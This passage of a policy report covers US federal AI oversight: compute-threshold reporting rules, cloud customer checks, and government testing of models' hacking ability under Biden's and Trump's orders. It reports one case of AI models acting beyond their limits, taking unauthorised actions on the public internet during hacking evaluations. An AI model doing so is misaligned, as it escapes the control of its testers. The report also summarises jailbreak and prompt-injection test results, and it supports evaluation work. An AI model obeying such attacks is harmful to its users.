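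The threshold for clusters was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster at that threshold would need a million seconds, or just under 12 days, to perform 10^26 operations at full speed. Real training runs are slower, so the rule covered clusters that could train a reportable model in weeks.

In September 2024 BIS judged that the threshold was higher than "all or virtually all models in use". It estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them wealthy technology firms. So Biden had set the threshold to cover the next generation of models rather than the existing one. This was reasonable for an early warning system, because developers could tell in advance whether they would have to report, officials could check this against the developers' computing capacity, and small companies could ignore the requirement.

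But the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor proxy for its danger. Developers would have had to report an enormous model that was bad at writing code, but not a smaller one trained specifically for hacking. They can also get more ability from the same computing by using better data or by training a small model on a large one's answers. Some gains come after training, such as from better software around the model, and these would not have raised the count.

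BIS responded that it would update the threshold as the technology changed. This was only a partial answer, because any lower threshold would cover more harmless models along with the dangerous ones. Still, the threshold triggered only a report, so the models it missed were a more serious problem than the paperwork a false alarm would have created.

BIS's proposal may have made this slightly worse. Biden's order covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in total, while the proposal covered any "training run" above that figure. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and the proposal did not make clear whether they had to add up the operations from all the stages. Trump's June 2026 order has no compute threshold and relies on tests of hacking ability.

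### What cloud companies would have reported

Hackers often rent the servers they attack from. A foreign group can open an account with an American cloud company, use it for an attack and move to another provider before investigators catch up. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, Trump signed an order to make cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers, as the software industry group BSA (2024) noted in its comments on Biden's plan.

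Biden's order built on Trump's. Section 4.2(c) called for a report whenever a foreign person used an American cloud company to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Section 4.2(d) extended the identity checks to customers of foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud capacity and sell it on. Commerce combined these requirements with Trump's checks on direct customers in one draft rule of 29 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

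Under the draft, a cloud company would have had 15 days to report a foreign customer's training run. The report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment and internet addresses, as well as the run's estimated number of operations, start and end dates, and chip type. It would also have covered how the customer protected the model's weights and whether anyone had accessed them without authorisation in the past four years. A reseller would have reported to its American supplier, which would have forwarded the report to Commerce.

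In one of the draft's examples, an American company that invested in a foreign one and paid partly in computing credits would have had to report the deal once it had reason to believe the credits would go towards training such a model. The draft also treated wilful ignorance as knowledge, so a cloud company could not have protected itself by choosing not to find out.

The draft covered any model with the technical features of a dual-use foundation model that could "aid or automate aspects of" an attack, and the listed aspects ranged from finding flaws to deceiving people and spreading disinformation. Almost any good chatbot can write a deceptive email, so this test alone would have excluded very little. The effective limit would have come from technical conditions that Commerce planned to publish later. Until then, Biden's order set the limit at 10^26 operations on a cluster above the 10^20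 line.

Each provider would have designed its own identity checks, as long as they let it form a reasonable belief about who a foreign customer was. It would also have had to check the customer's owners, including anyone who held at least 25% of the business, and keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used. A provider that found a reseller was not running such checks would have had to end the relationship within 30 days.

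A cloud company that hid a customer's training run would have faced far heavier penalties than a developer that hid its own, because the rule for cloud companies was based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A civil fine could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of $1 million and, for an individual, 20 years in prison.

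This draft would have let Commerce ban or restrict cloud accounts for a foreign person, or for customers in a foreign country, after finding a pattern of abuse. That power came from Trump's 2021 order. The draft would not have let Commerce block the release of a model.

People who commented before the draft appeared generally supported identity checks, but some told Commerce that skilled attackers would evade them. Others warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the goal but predicted that the proposed measures would not work. Commerce responded by letting providers fit their checks to their own risks and by offering exemptions to those with good security practices. This eased the burden on honest companies but did little to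 address evasion. Providers would have had to verify only foreign customers, so an attacker who could pass as an American would have avoided the check.

The training reports had a different weakness, in that most attackers don't need to train a large model. The group that misused Claude Code in 2025 used a finished model through its developer's own service, and the attackers in autumn 2026 used open models or illegally resold access. The reports would have been more useful for showing which foreign companies and governments were building frontier models on American computers.

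The rule's cost was uncertain because Commerce did not know how many firms resold cloud services. It estimated that the rule might affect between 25 and 1,837 firms, and that yearly updates to the identity checks would cost each firm between about $4,900 and $39,600. Its estimates of the total cost of those updates ranged from under $100,000 to nearly $73 million a year. The top figure was probably much too high, since it counted every telecommunications reseller in the country and Commerce thought the rule would not apply to most of them.

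### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

The developers' reports cost much less but caused a bigger political fight, because Biden had required them under the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed at the start of the Korean War to increase military production. By late January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were all trying to weaken the reporting requirement, according to a Politico story in AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024).

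Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told a House committee in March that the order "flips the Defense Production Act on its head". According to R Street's *Testimony in Review*, he argued that Biden had turned a law for encouraging production into one for curtailing innovation. Chilson (2024) accepted that a president may direct how federal agencies use AI, but objected to new obligations on private companies.

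A member from South Carolina argued at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that the act was for wars and temporary emergencies, and that the new powers had "no logical sunset" because AI was not going away. The member called this use of the act "illegal" and cited a letter from the attorneys general of 20 states. Axios' *GOP digs in on Biden's use of defense powers for AI* (2023) reported that Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, found it inconsistent that Biden would use the act for AI but not to speed up environmental permits for chip factories.

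In the September proposal, BIS based its legal authority on the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. BIS said makers of military equipment, spy satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models, whether the models were reliable, and whether an enemy could disable them or use them for attacks.

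BIS had the stronger argument on whether it could question companies at all. It already used the same section of the act to survey other industries in peacetime, so the lack of a war was no obstacle. Thierer's objection would also have been stronger if the order had restricted models rather than only requiring companies to describe them.

The critics had a stronger argument about the scope of the questions. A permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter does not much resemble a study of industrial capacity. BIS argued that the two were connected because the defence industry had to prepare for enemies who would use these models. That argument is convincing for questions about hacking, because companies that sell cyber defences are part of the industry, but weak for questions about a model's ability to copy itself. Trump revoked the order before any court had ruled on the dispute.

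In February 2026, Trump's defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened a much more forceful use of the same law to make Anthropic drop limits on how the Pentagon could use its models, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI argued in a commentary on the threat that what the act allows depends entirely on what the government demands. By that standard, Biden's demand for information had a stronger legal basis than a demand that a company change its product or its terms.

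The burden on developers was small. BIS expected quarterly reporting to take all companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months' work for one person.

Keeping the reports secret was a more serious concern. They would have gathered the training plans and security arrangements of every leading American developer in one place, which would have made them a major target for foreign spies. BIS acknowledged that the information was "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, which suggests that it had not decided how to do so by September 2024.

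### What became of the rules

Commerce does not appear to have finalized or formally withdrawn either rule. The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment on the proposed rule on quarterly notices. Even if BIS had finished that rule within weeks, the next notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed the reporting rule as unfinished in November 2024 (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*) and the cloud rule as unfinished in March 2025 (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*).

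Section 4.2 is known to have produced only one round of confidential survey answers, in early 2024. Cloud companies never had to report a foreign training run or check a reseller's customers under these rules. Biden's officials are partly to blame, because they took more than ten months to propose the quarterly notices and left the cloud rule unfinished for almost a year after publishing the draft.

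The legal powers behind both rules remained after Trump revoked the order. BIS had planned to collect the quarterly reports through an existing survey programme, using authority that the president delegated to Commerce in 2012, so Trump's officials could have sent developers another compulsory survey without a new law. Trump's own 2021 order on cloud customers also stayed in place, so Commerce still had a basis for identity checks on direct foreign customers.

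Anthropic discussed the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview with officials before announcing the model in April 2026, though no general federal rule required developers to report such results.

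## Who tests models for hacking ability before release?

Federal officials rely on agreements with companies to test models before release. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), a small body inside NIST that Trump's officials renamed CAISI, has done most of the known testing. In June 2026 Trump gave the NSA the deciding role in judging models' hacking ability, but NSA staff had been helping with these tests since Biden's presidency.

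### Testing under Biden

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) signed its first agreements on access to new models, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service noted that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests. AISI also had no power to delay a release.

In October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that divided model testing between AISI and the NSA. It made AISI the industry's main point of contact for voluntary testing, and told it to try to test at least two frontier models within 180 days for hacking ability and other dangers. It gave the NSA 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could help with offensive cyber operations. Trump later gave classified NSA testing a much larger role.

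The following month, AISI set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). It brought in specialists from other agencies, who could take part in tests and comment on them. CAISI was still convening the taskforce in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

AISI ran its first two published tests jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. The two institutes tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. They gave each company their findings before its model's release and published them four weeks afterwards for Claude and two weeks afterwards for o1.

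### How the 2024 tests worked

Both institutes used "capture the flag" challenges, a format borrowed from hacking competitions. Someone hides a short string of text, the flag, in a computer system, and the player has to break in and find it. Scoring is easy because a program can check whether the player submitted the right string.

The Americans used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers had taken from four professional-level competitions. The testers' software sent the model a description of the task and the available tools. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual computer and returned the output so the model could choose its next command. An attempt failed if the model had not submitted the flag after 100 messages. Each model attempted every challenge ten times.

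The British institute used 47 challenges, 32 of which it had developed privately. A model is less likely to have learned the answers to private challenges from its training data. Experts graded each challenge by the skill a person would need to complete it. In one apprentice-level challenge, the model had to break out of a restricted part of a Linux system.

| Model tested | 40 American challenges | Best comparison model | British apprentice-level tasks | Best comparison model |
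| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 32.5% | 35% | 36% | 29% |
| o1 | 45% | 35% | 36% | 46% |

These results come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The summary of the fuller technical report on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) lists o1's apprentice-level score as 46%, but the results section lists 36%, as in the table.

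The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the comparison model in the December test, scored 46% on the British apprentice-level tasks, up from 36% a month before. The December test had only 13 tasks at that level, so the ten-point difference was little more than one task. A small change in the prompts or in the software around the model could easily have caused it.

The scores for o1 use a measure called Pass@10, which counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. This can be much higher than the success rate of individual attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 1 − 0.9^10 = 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. On the American challenges, o1 scored 45% by this measure, but only 34.5% of its individual attempts succeeded. Pass@10 makes sense for an attacker who can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked,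 but less so for one whose first failure would alert the defenders.

The scores were also imprecise because there were only 40 challenges. The testers estimated the standard error, a measure of how much a score might vary with a different selection of challenges, as √(p(1 − p)/(N − 1)) for a model that solved a share p of N challenges. For o1, which solved 45%, this is about 8 percentage points, nearly as much as its ten-point lead. But the standard error understates how clear o1's lead was on this set, because the models all tried the same challenges and o1 solved every one that any comparison model solved, plus three more, all three in cryptography.

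None of the models solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read records of the attempts and gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and how the models might do at real work. The institutes concluded that o1's abilities were largely on a par with those of existing models, apart from the gain in cryptography. That conclusion was reassuring and probably right at the time, given how far the models were from solving the harder challenges.

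The institutes were right to call their findings preliminary. The early version of o1 had trouble using its tools, and the testers had limited time to work around this. They also spent much less on each task than a person would have charged to do it. The scores are therefore a better guide to o1's minimum ability than to its maximum.

The November test also covered safeguards. The American testers tried publicly available "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around safeguards, and most worked on Claude. The British testers also used private jailbreaks and could routinely get past the safeguards. These results supported the clause in Biden's order under which safeguards did not exempt a model.

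### The change to CAISI

After AISI became CAISI in June 2025, it kept its Biden-era role as the industry's main contact for testing and took on work more related to competition. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists its tasks under the Action Plan, including assessing the abilities of American and rival models, the spread of foreign AI, and possible foreign influence through that AI.

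Work with American companies continued in July 2025, when CAISI and OpenAI looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can carry out tasks on a user's behalf. They tested whether attackers could exploit the agent, rather than whether it could help with hacking. Both matter to cybersecurity, and a company has an obvious commercial reason to cooperate in finding flaws in its own product.

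In September, CAISI compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 sets of tasks. The American lead was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. DeepSeek's safeguards were also much weaker. Its most secure model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models.

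Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by declaring that "American AI dominates". This was a political use of a technical evaluation, and it could make foreign readers doubt the centre's neutrality. The evaluation was still useful to anyone choosing an AI agent, because it found that the DeepSeek agents were 12 times more likely than the leading American ones to obey malicious instructions planted by an outsider. A better test of CAISI's independence would be how readily it publishes a result that embarrasses an American company, as AISI did in 2024 when it reported how easily its testers got past Claude's safeguards.

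### The 2026 results

CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but behind the leading American ones. By 2026 CAISI was publishing such evaluations every few months and including American models for comparison.

One of CAISI's main hacking tests was CTF-Archive-Diamond, which it based on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a training site run by Arizona State University. Another was ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns points for each stage it reaches, from making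 the program crash to running code of its choice on the target.

| Model | Developer | CTF-Archive-Diamond | ExploitBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 66% | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 48% | 38% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai (China) | 39% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | 32%, estimated from part of the set | No score |

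The model that looks most dangerous in these figures, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), depends on the test. GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead of Mythos on the capture-the-flag challenges, but Mythos was far ahead at building exploits. That fits Epoch AI's finding that Mythos's clearest jump was in exploiting flaws. Officials who set a threshold for hacking ability therefore have to decide which kind of ability they care about most.

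ExploitBench gives the model a flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model can find one. The test most closely resembles the race between attackers and defenders after a software maker publishes a fix.

CAISI also combines scores from many tests into a single scale, using a method from school examinations called item response theory. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the formula. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

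pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by roughly 13 (3^2.3), so on a task that DeepSeek had a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

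DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models on this scale, which covered mathematics, science, software engineering and abstract reasoning as well as hacking. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of around two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because it chose its tests before it saw the results and used some that DeepSeek could not have trained on. The difference is also a good argument for government testing, since developers choose which results to advertise.

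The gap in hacking ability was smaller for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. CAISI judged it to be about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months before GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the testers presented this as an ordinary technical task.

### A simulated company network

On 23 July 2026 the American and British institutes published a joint test of Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within four days, and the institutes had no power to stop it. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take over the network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

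Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and GLM-5.2 reached step 11. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. One of the best two completed the whole attack in six of its ten attempts, and the other in seven. Kimi K3 completed it once. The institutes concluded from this that Kimi K3 could attack a small, weakly defended company by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network.

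Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but never managed to run its own code on the target, which the best American models did for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.2 scored 24% in this comparison and 21% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, which is another reason not to read much into small differences between scores.

Attacking a simulated network such as "The Last Ones" is closer to a real attack than solving a single puzzle is. But the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders made sure that a route to the end existed. A real company's network might have no such route, or its staff might notice the intruder halfway through. These differences make a model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network.

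Other features of the tests make models look less dangerous than they are. Testers often have less time than an attacker to get the most out of a model, and an attacker can also guide it past the steps where it gets stuck. In the GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI turned off the filters that screen requests to the American models but left the refusals that developers had trained into the models. Refusing part of a task lowers a model's score even if it has the skill to complete that part.

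People also can't predict from a score how much damage attackers will do, because that depends on their targets. In autumn 2026, for example, attackers succeeded with cheap open models against targets with poor basic security. The tests are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions and for spotting sudden jumps in ability, such as Mythos's in building exploits.

Testing has its own dangers as models improve. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had taken actions on the public internet without the testers' authorisation during two outside evaluations of hacking ability, one of them by the British institute.

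### More companies, fewer published results

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. The agreements also allowed CAISI to test models in classified facilities, a month before Trump's order on frontier models.

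Government testing before release grew under Trump, covering five of the leading developers, up from two under Biden, and giving testers better access. This is strong evidence against the idea that Trump simply dismantled Biden's work on AI safety. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) also traced the testing process back to Biden and expected CAISI's experts to play a meaningful part in reviews under the new order.

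The government did not become more open about its testing. In 2024 AISI published its methods and results for two new American models within weeks of their release. CAISI's detailed reports in 2025 and 2026 were mostly about Chinese models, and most of its 40-odd evaluations appear to be unpublished. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a system could help attackers. But CAISI's reports on Chinese models also include scores for American models, which shows that it can publish useful results without revealing such details.

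The centre stayed small under both administrations. Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on setting up AISI in fiscal year 2024, far less than the cost of training a frontier model. Trump's June 2026 order provided no new money for testing.

CAISI has relied partly on outside help. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, signed a research agreement with it that the two announced in February 2025, after Trump took office. The first result came in October 2026, in the form of a set of 600 chemistry questions, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The government had chosen the subject, which shows that its interest in testing was not limited to hacking. (CAISSI is the centre's latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.)

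Cooperation with other countries also continued after the change of president, although the word "safety" largely disappeared from the names of the bodies involved. The British and American institutes were still testing models together in July 2026. A wider group of national institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, has published a list of shared practices and open questions, available on NIST's news pages.

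### NIST or the NSA?

Trump's June 2026 order gave NIST only a consulting role in judging models' hacking ability. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). He did not name the companies taking part.

The NSA has advantages as a tester. Its staff break into foreign systems and defend American ones, so they know which techniques work against a defended network. They can also compare the flaws and methods a model finds with those the government keeps secret, which NIST's published tests cannot do. The agency already has secure buildings and a large technical workforce.

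VandeHei (2026) went further in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writing that only the NSA had the skills and staff to test the best models for the government. This seems inconsistent with CAISI's record of more than 40 evaluations. The claim is more plausible for codebreaking, the subject of his article, because much of the relevant knowledge is classified. He also reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed them down, but he named no sources.

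NIST's main advantage is that outsiders can check its work. When CAISI publishes its task sets, settings and margins of error, a developer or a foreign institute can repeat the test and object if something is wrong. But developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, so CAISI keeps some tests private. It can still describe a private test well enough for experts to judge whether the method makes sense.

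Companies and allies may also find NIST easier to trust than the NSA. NIST writes standards and has no use of its own for new ways to break into computers. The NSA can use them for spying, so a developer that gives it an unreleased model may wonder whether the agency will report all the flaws it finds or keep some secret. The NSA shares secrets with close partners such as Britain, but many other countries where American companies sell their models would have to accept its conclusions without being able to check them.

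A further problem, according to Mingyan Liu's policy proposal *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), is that under the order the NSA's director both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch mistakes. Liu wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors, while government agencies keep the final decision.

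This proposal is sensible because such centres already have cleared staff and secure facilities and do not depend on AI developers for money. But many of them work for the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency they were checking than of the companies. An extra assessor would also use up some of the 30 days the order allows for early access.

Neither NIST nor the NSA is independent of the president. CAISI answers to the Commerce Secretary and the NSA to the Defense Secretary. CSIS pointed out that Trump's order gives the White House chief of staff a role in designating covered models, and argued that this puts political judgement ahead of technical expertise.

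The NSA should probably run the tests that need classified knowledge, and CAISI should run the rest, publish what it can and check the NSA's methods. The two already work together through the taskforce, and AI companies reported their recent progress on codebreaking mathematics to both. A published score is less useful as a warning, though, if the threshold it should be compared with is secret. When the White House announced in August 2026 that its testing framework was final, it did not disclose how the tests would measure a model (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

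## What does Trump's June 2026 order ask of AI developers?

Executive Order 14409 puts no legal duty on AI developers. In section 3, Trump told federal agencies to build a voluntary scheme for testing the models that are best at hacking. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who hack with AI. Trump left the details that matter most to developers to classified tests and a framework that the White House has refused to publish.

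### Section 3, clause by clause

Trump gave three members of his cabinet 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the scheme: the Treasury Secretary, the Defense Secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the Homeland Security Secretary (acting through CISA's director). They had to consult the White House chief of staff, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Secretary.

**Clause (a)** required the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities", and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The clause contains no score, sample task or list of abilities, so a developer can't tell from the order whether its model would qualify. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

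The NSA's director then makes "such a determination", after consulting other officials. The phrase is ambiguous because the previous sentence mentions both setting a threshold and sharing assessments. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, took it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, seems to have read it as a power over the sharing of assessments, judging by his office's *CAISI Letter* (2026). The first reading is more likely, since three departments set the threshold jointly and someone has to apply it to each model.

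**Clause (b)** told the same officials to design a framework through which developers "would be able to" do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under agreed rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early, so that they can secure critical infrastructure

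*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, from the newsletter hightechir, points out that a developer must approach the government to learn whether its model is covered, because the benchmark is classified. Even a reluctant company therefore has a reason to take part.

It was also new for developers and officials to choose partners together, since Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen their own in the spring. Under the order, officials have a say in which banks, utilities and software makers can use a powerful model before their competitors, but the order contains no criteria for choosing them beyond its general aims of secure innovation and stronger infrastructure.

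**Clause (c)** bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a compulsory licensing system, but it applies only to "this section", and section 5 of the order preserves all existing agency powers under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking clause (c). Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and some critics now argue that a licensing system exists in practice.

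The order sets no rules for what happens after a test. It gives officials no deadline for sharing results with the developer, and it does not require the developer to fix problems officials find. It also provides no procedure for challenging a designation.

### When the 30 days run

The order refers to government access for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner and gets access first. Many reports instead described the 30 days as a period before public release. Breaking Defense (2026), for instance, wrote that the government and selected partners would get early access for 30 days "prior to publication".

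Suppose a developer gives the NSA a model on 1 September. The developer could then share it with a group of banks and software makers on 1 October, giving them two months to find and repair flaws before the public release on 1 December. The order limits only the government's period of sole access and doesn't specify how long the partners' stage should last.

This makes the scheme more useful to defenders than the common description suggests, because their head start can last longer than a month. Testers still get 30 days at most, and the order sets no minimum, so a developer could offer the government two days and stay within its terms.

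### Section 4: prosecuting hackers who use AI

Section 4 tells the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing existing laws against identity fraud, unauthorised access to computers and wire fraud when the offender used AI. It creates no new crime. The section covers anyone who uses AI to break into or damage a computer, uses AI during a break-in to commit another crime, or sends an AI agent to take data unlawfully for later criminal use.

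The section contains no direct requests or requirements for developers, but prosecutors will often need developers' records to show what a suspect told a model to do. The Congressional Research Service lists the section as a continuing task with no due date. It will probably affect criminals within reach of American courts more than state-sponsored groups like the one that misused Claude Code in 2025.

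### The two orders compared

The closest counterpart in Biden's Order 14110 is section 4.2(a), which required developers to send reports to the Commerce Department.

| Point | Biden's Order 14110 | Trump's Order 14409 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports | Voluntary |
| What triggers it | Computing power used in training, as a temporary rule | Measured hacking ability |
| Dangers | Hacking, mass-casualty weapons, evasion of human control and others | Hacking |
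| Criteria | Public | Classified |
| Lead | Commerce | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding on models |
| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures and the developer's own test results | The model itself |
| Timing | No link to release | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners |
| Outside access | None | Trusted partners chosen jointly |

Government testing of AI models was voluntary under both presidents. Biden required developers to describe their models, but AISI tested the models by agreement. Trump dropped the required reports and expanded the voluntary testing. His officials can therefore learn more about a model if its developer cooperates, but otherwise have no routine way to learn about it.

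A capability threshold measures danger better than a computing-power threshold, but officials can apply it only once there is a model to test. In his part of Ferren and Nguyen, Vinh Nguyen considered the definition of a covered model the most consequential part of the order and the hardest to carry out. He argued that a model that looks unremarkable when tested by itself could become a potent hacking tool once someone connects it to other software. He wanted the designation to apply to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

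There is good reason to keep the tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. But De Mooy (2026) showed in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that a government can publish a threshold without publishing its methods. For decades, American export rules have set public limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while officials have kept their methods for assessing products classified. She suggested doing the same for AI by stating in general terms which hacking abilities trigger a review.

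The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said that classification also lets the government widen or narrow its reviews without telling the public. Under Biden's scheme, a change in the threshold would have been public. That might have slowed officials down, but companies would have known whether the threshold applied to them.

The narrower list of dangers may leave a gap in this scheme. Theo Bearman, a contributor to Rosen and O'Brien, wanted the test for a covered model to include biological, chemical and nuclear risks, as well as a model's ability to speed up AI research. Otherwise the government might not anticipate those risks. CAISI can still test for some of them under its separate agreements.

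### Two imaginary models

Suppose one company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times Biden's reporting threshold. The model writes and translates well but fails beginners' hacking puzzles. A second company trains a 30-billion-parameter model with 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, then trains it further on software flaws until the model can find zero-day vulnerabilities and write working exploits for them.

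| Model | Biden's order | Trump's order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huge, poor at hacking | Its developer must report | Not covered |
| Small, good at hacking | Its developer need not report | Covered if the NSA's director designates it, but its developer may refuse to take part |

The first company's report under Biden's order would have done little to protect anyone from hackers, but it could still have been useful because officials also wanted to know about biological weapons and other dangers. Trump's order would not cover the company's model, though the company might have to ask the NSA to be sure.

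The small model shows a weakness in both orders. With 30 billion parameters, it might well fit Biden's written definition of a dual-use foundation model, but the temporary computing threshold determined who had to report, and this model is far below it. Trump's threshold is designed to catch such a model, but the order gives the NSA no way to learn that the model exists except from the developer. The developer could also refuse access and release the model.

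The small model is the more realistic worry, because hacking skill tends to come with general ability, so a huge model without it would be unusual. De Mooy recommended using a computing threshold only as a first screen, alongside tests for dangerous abilities and checks for major changes after training. This approach would probably catch both models, but only if developers had to take part.

### The framework of August 2026

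The officials met their deadline. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a White House official confirmed on 3 August that it was complete, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The companies likely to participate had little part in the final text. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the White House briefed companies on 4 August, according to people familiar with the plans cited in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

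The White House then decided to show the framework only to the companies taking part. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that uninvited companies did not know what it contained, and that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could become trusted partners. The order classified only the benchmarking process, and did not require the White House to publish the framework or to keep it secret.

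The public knows the terms only through anonymous people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework apparently does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that it excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies that they might add these models later.

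If the reports are accurate, the framework is narrower than the order because it excludes open models, while the order refers to "AI models" generally. The framework may also be wider, because "national security risks" could include dangers other than hacking, and the order bases its threshold on hacking ability alone.

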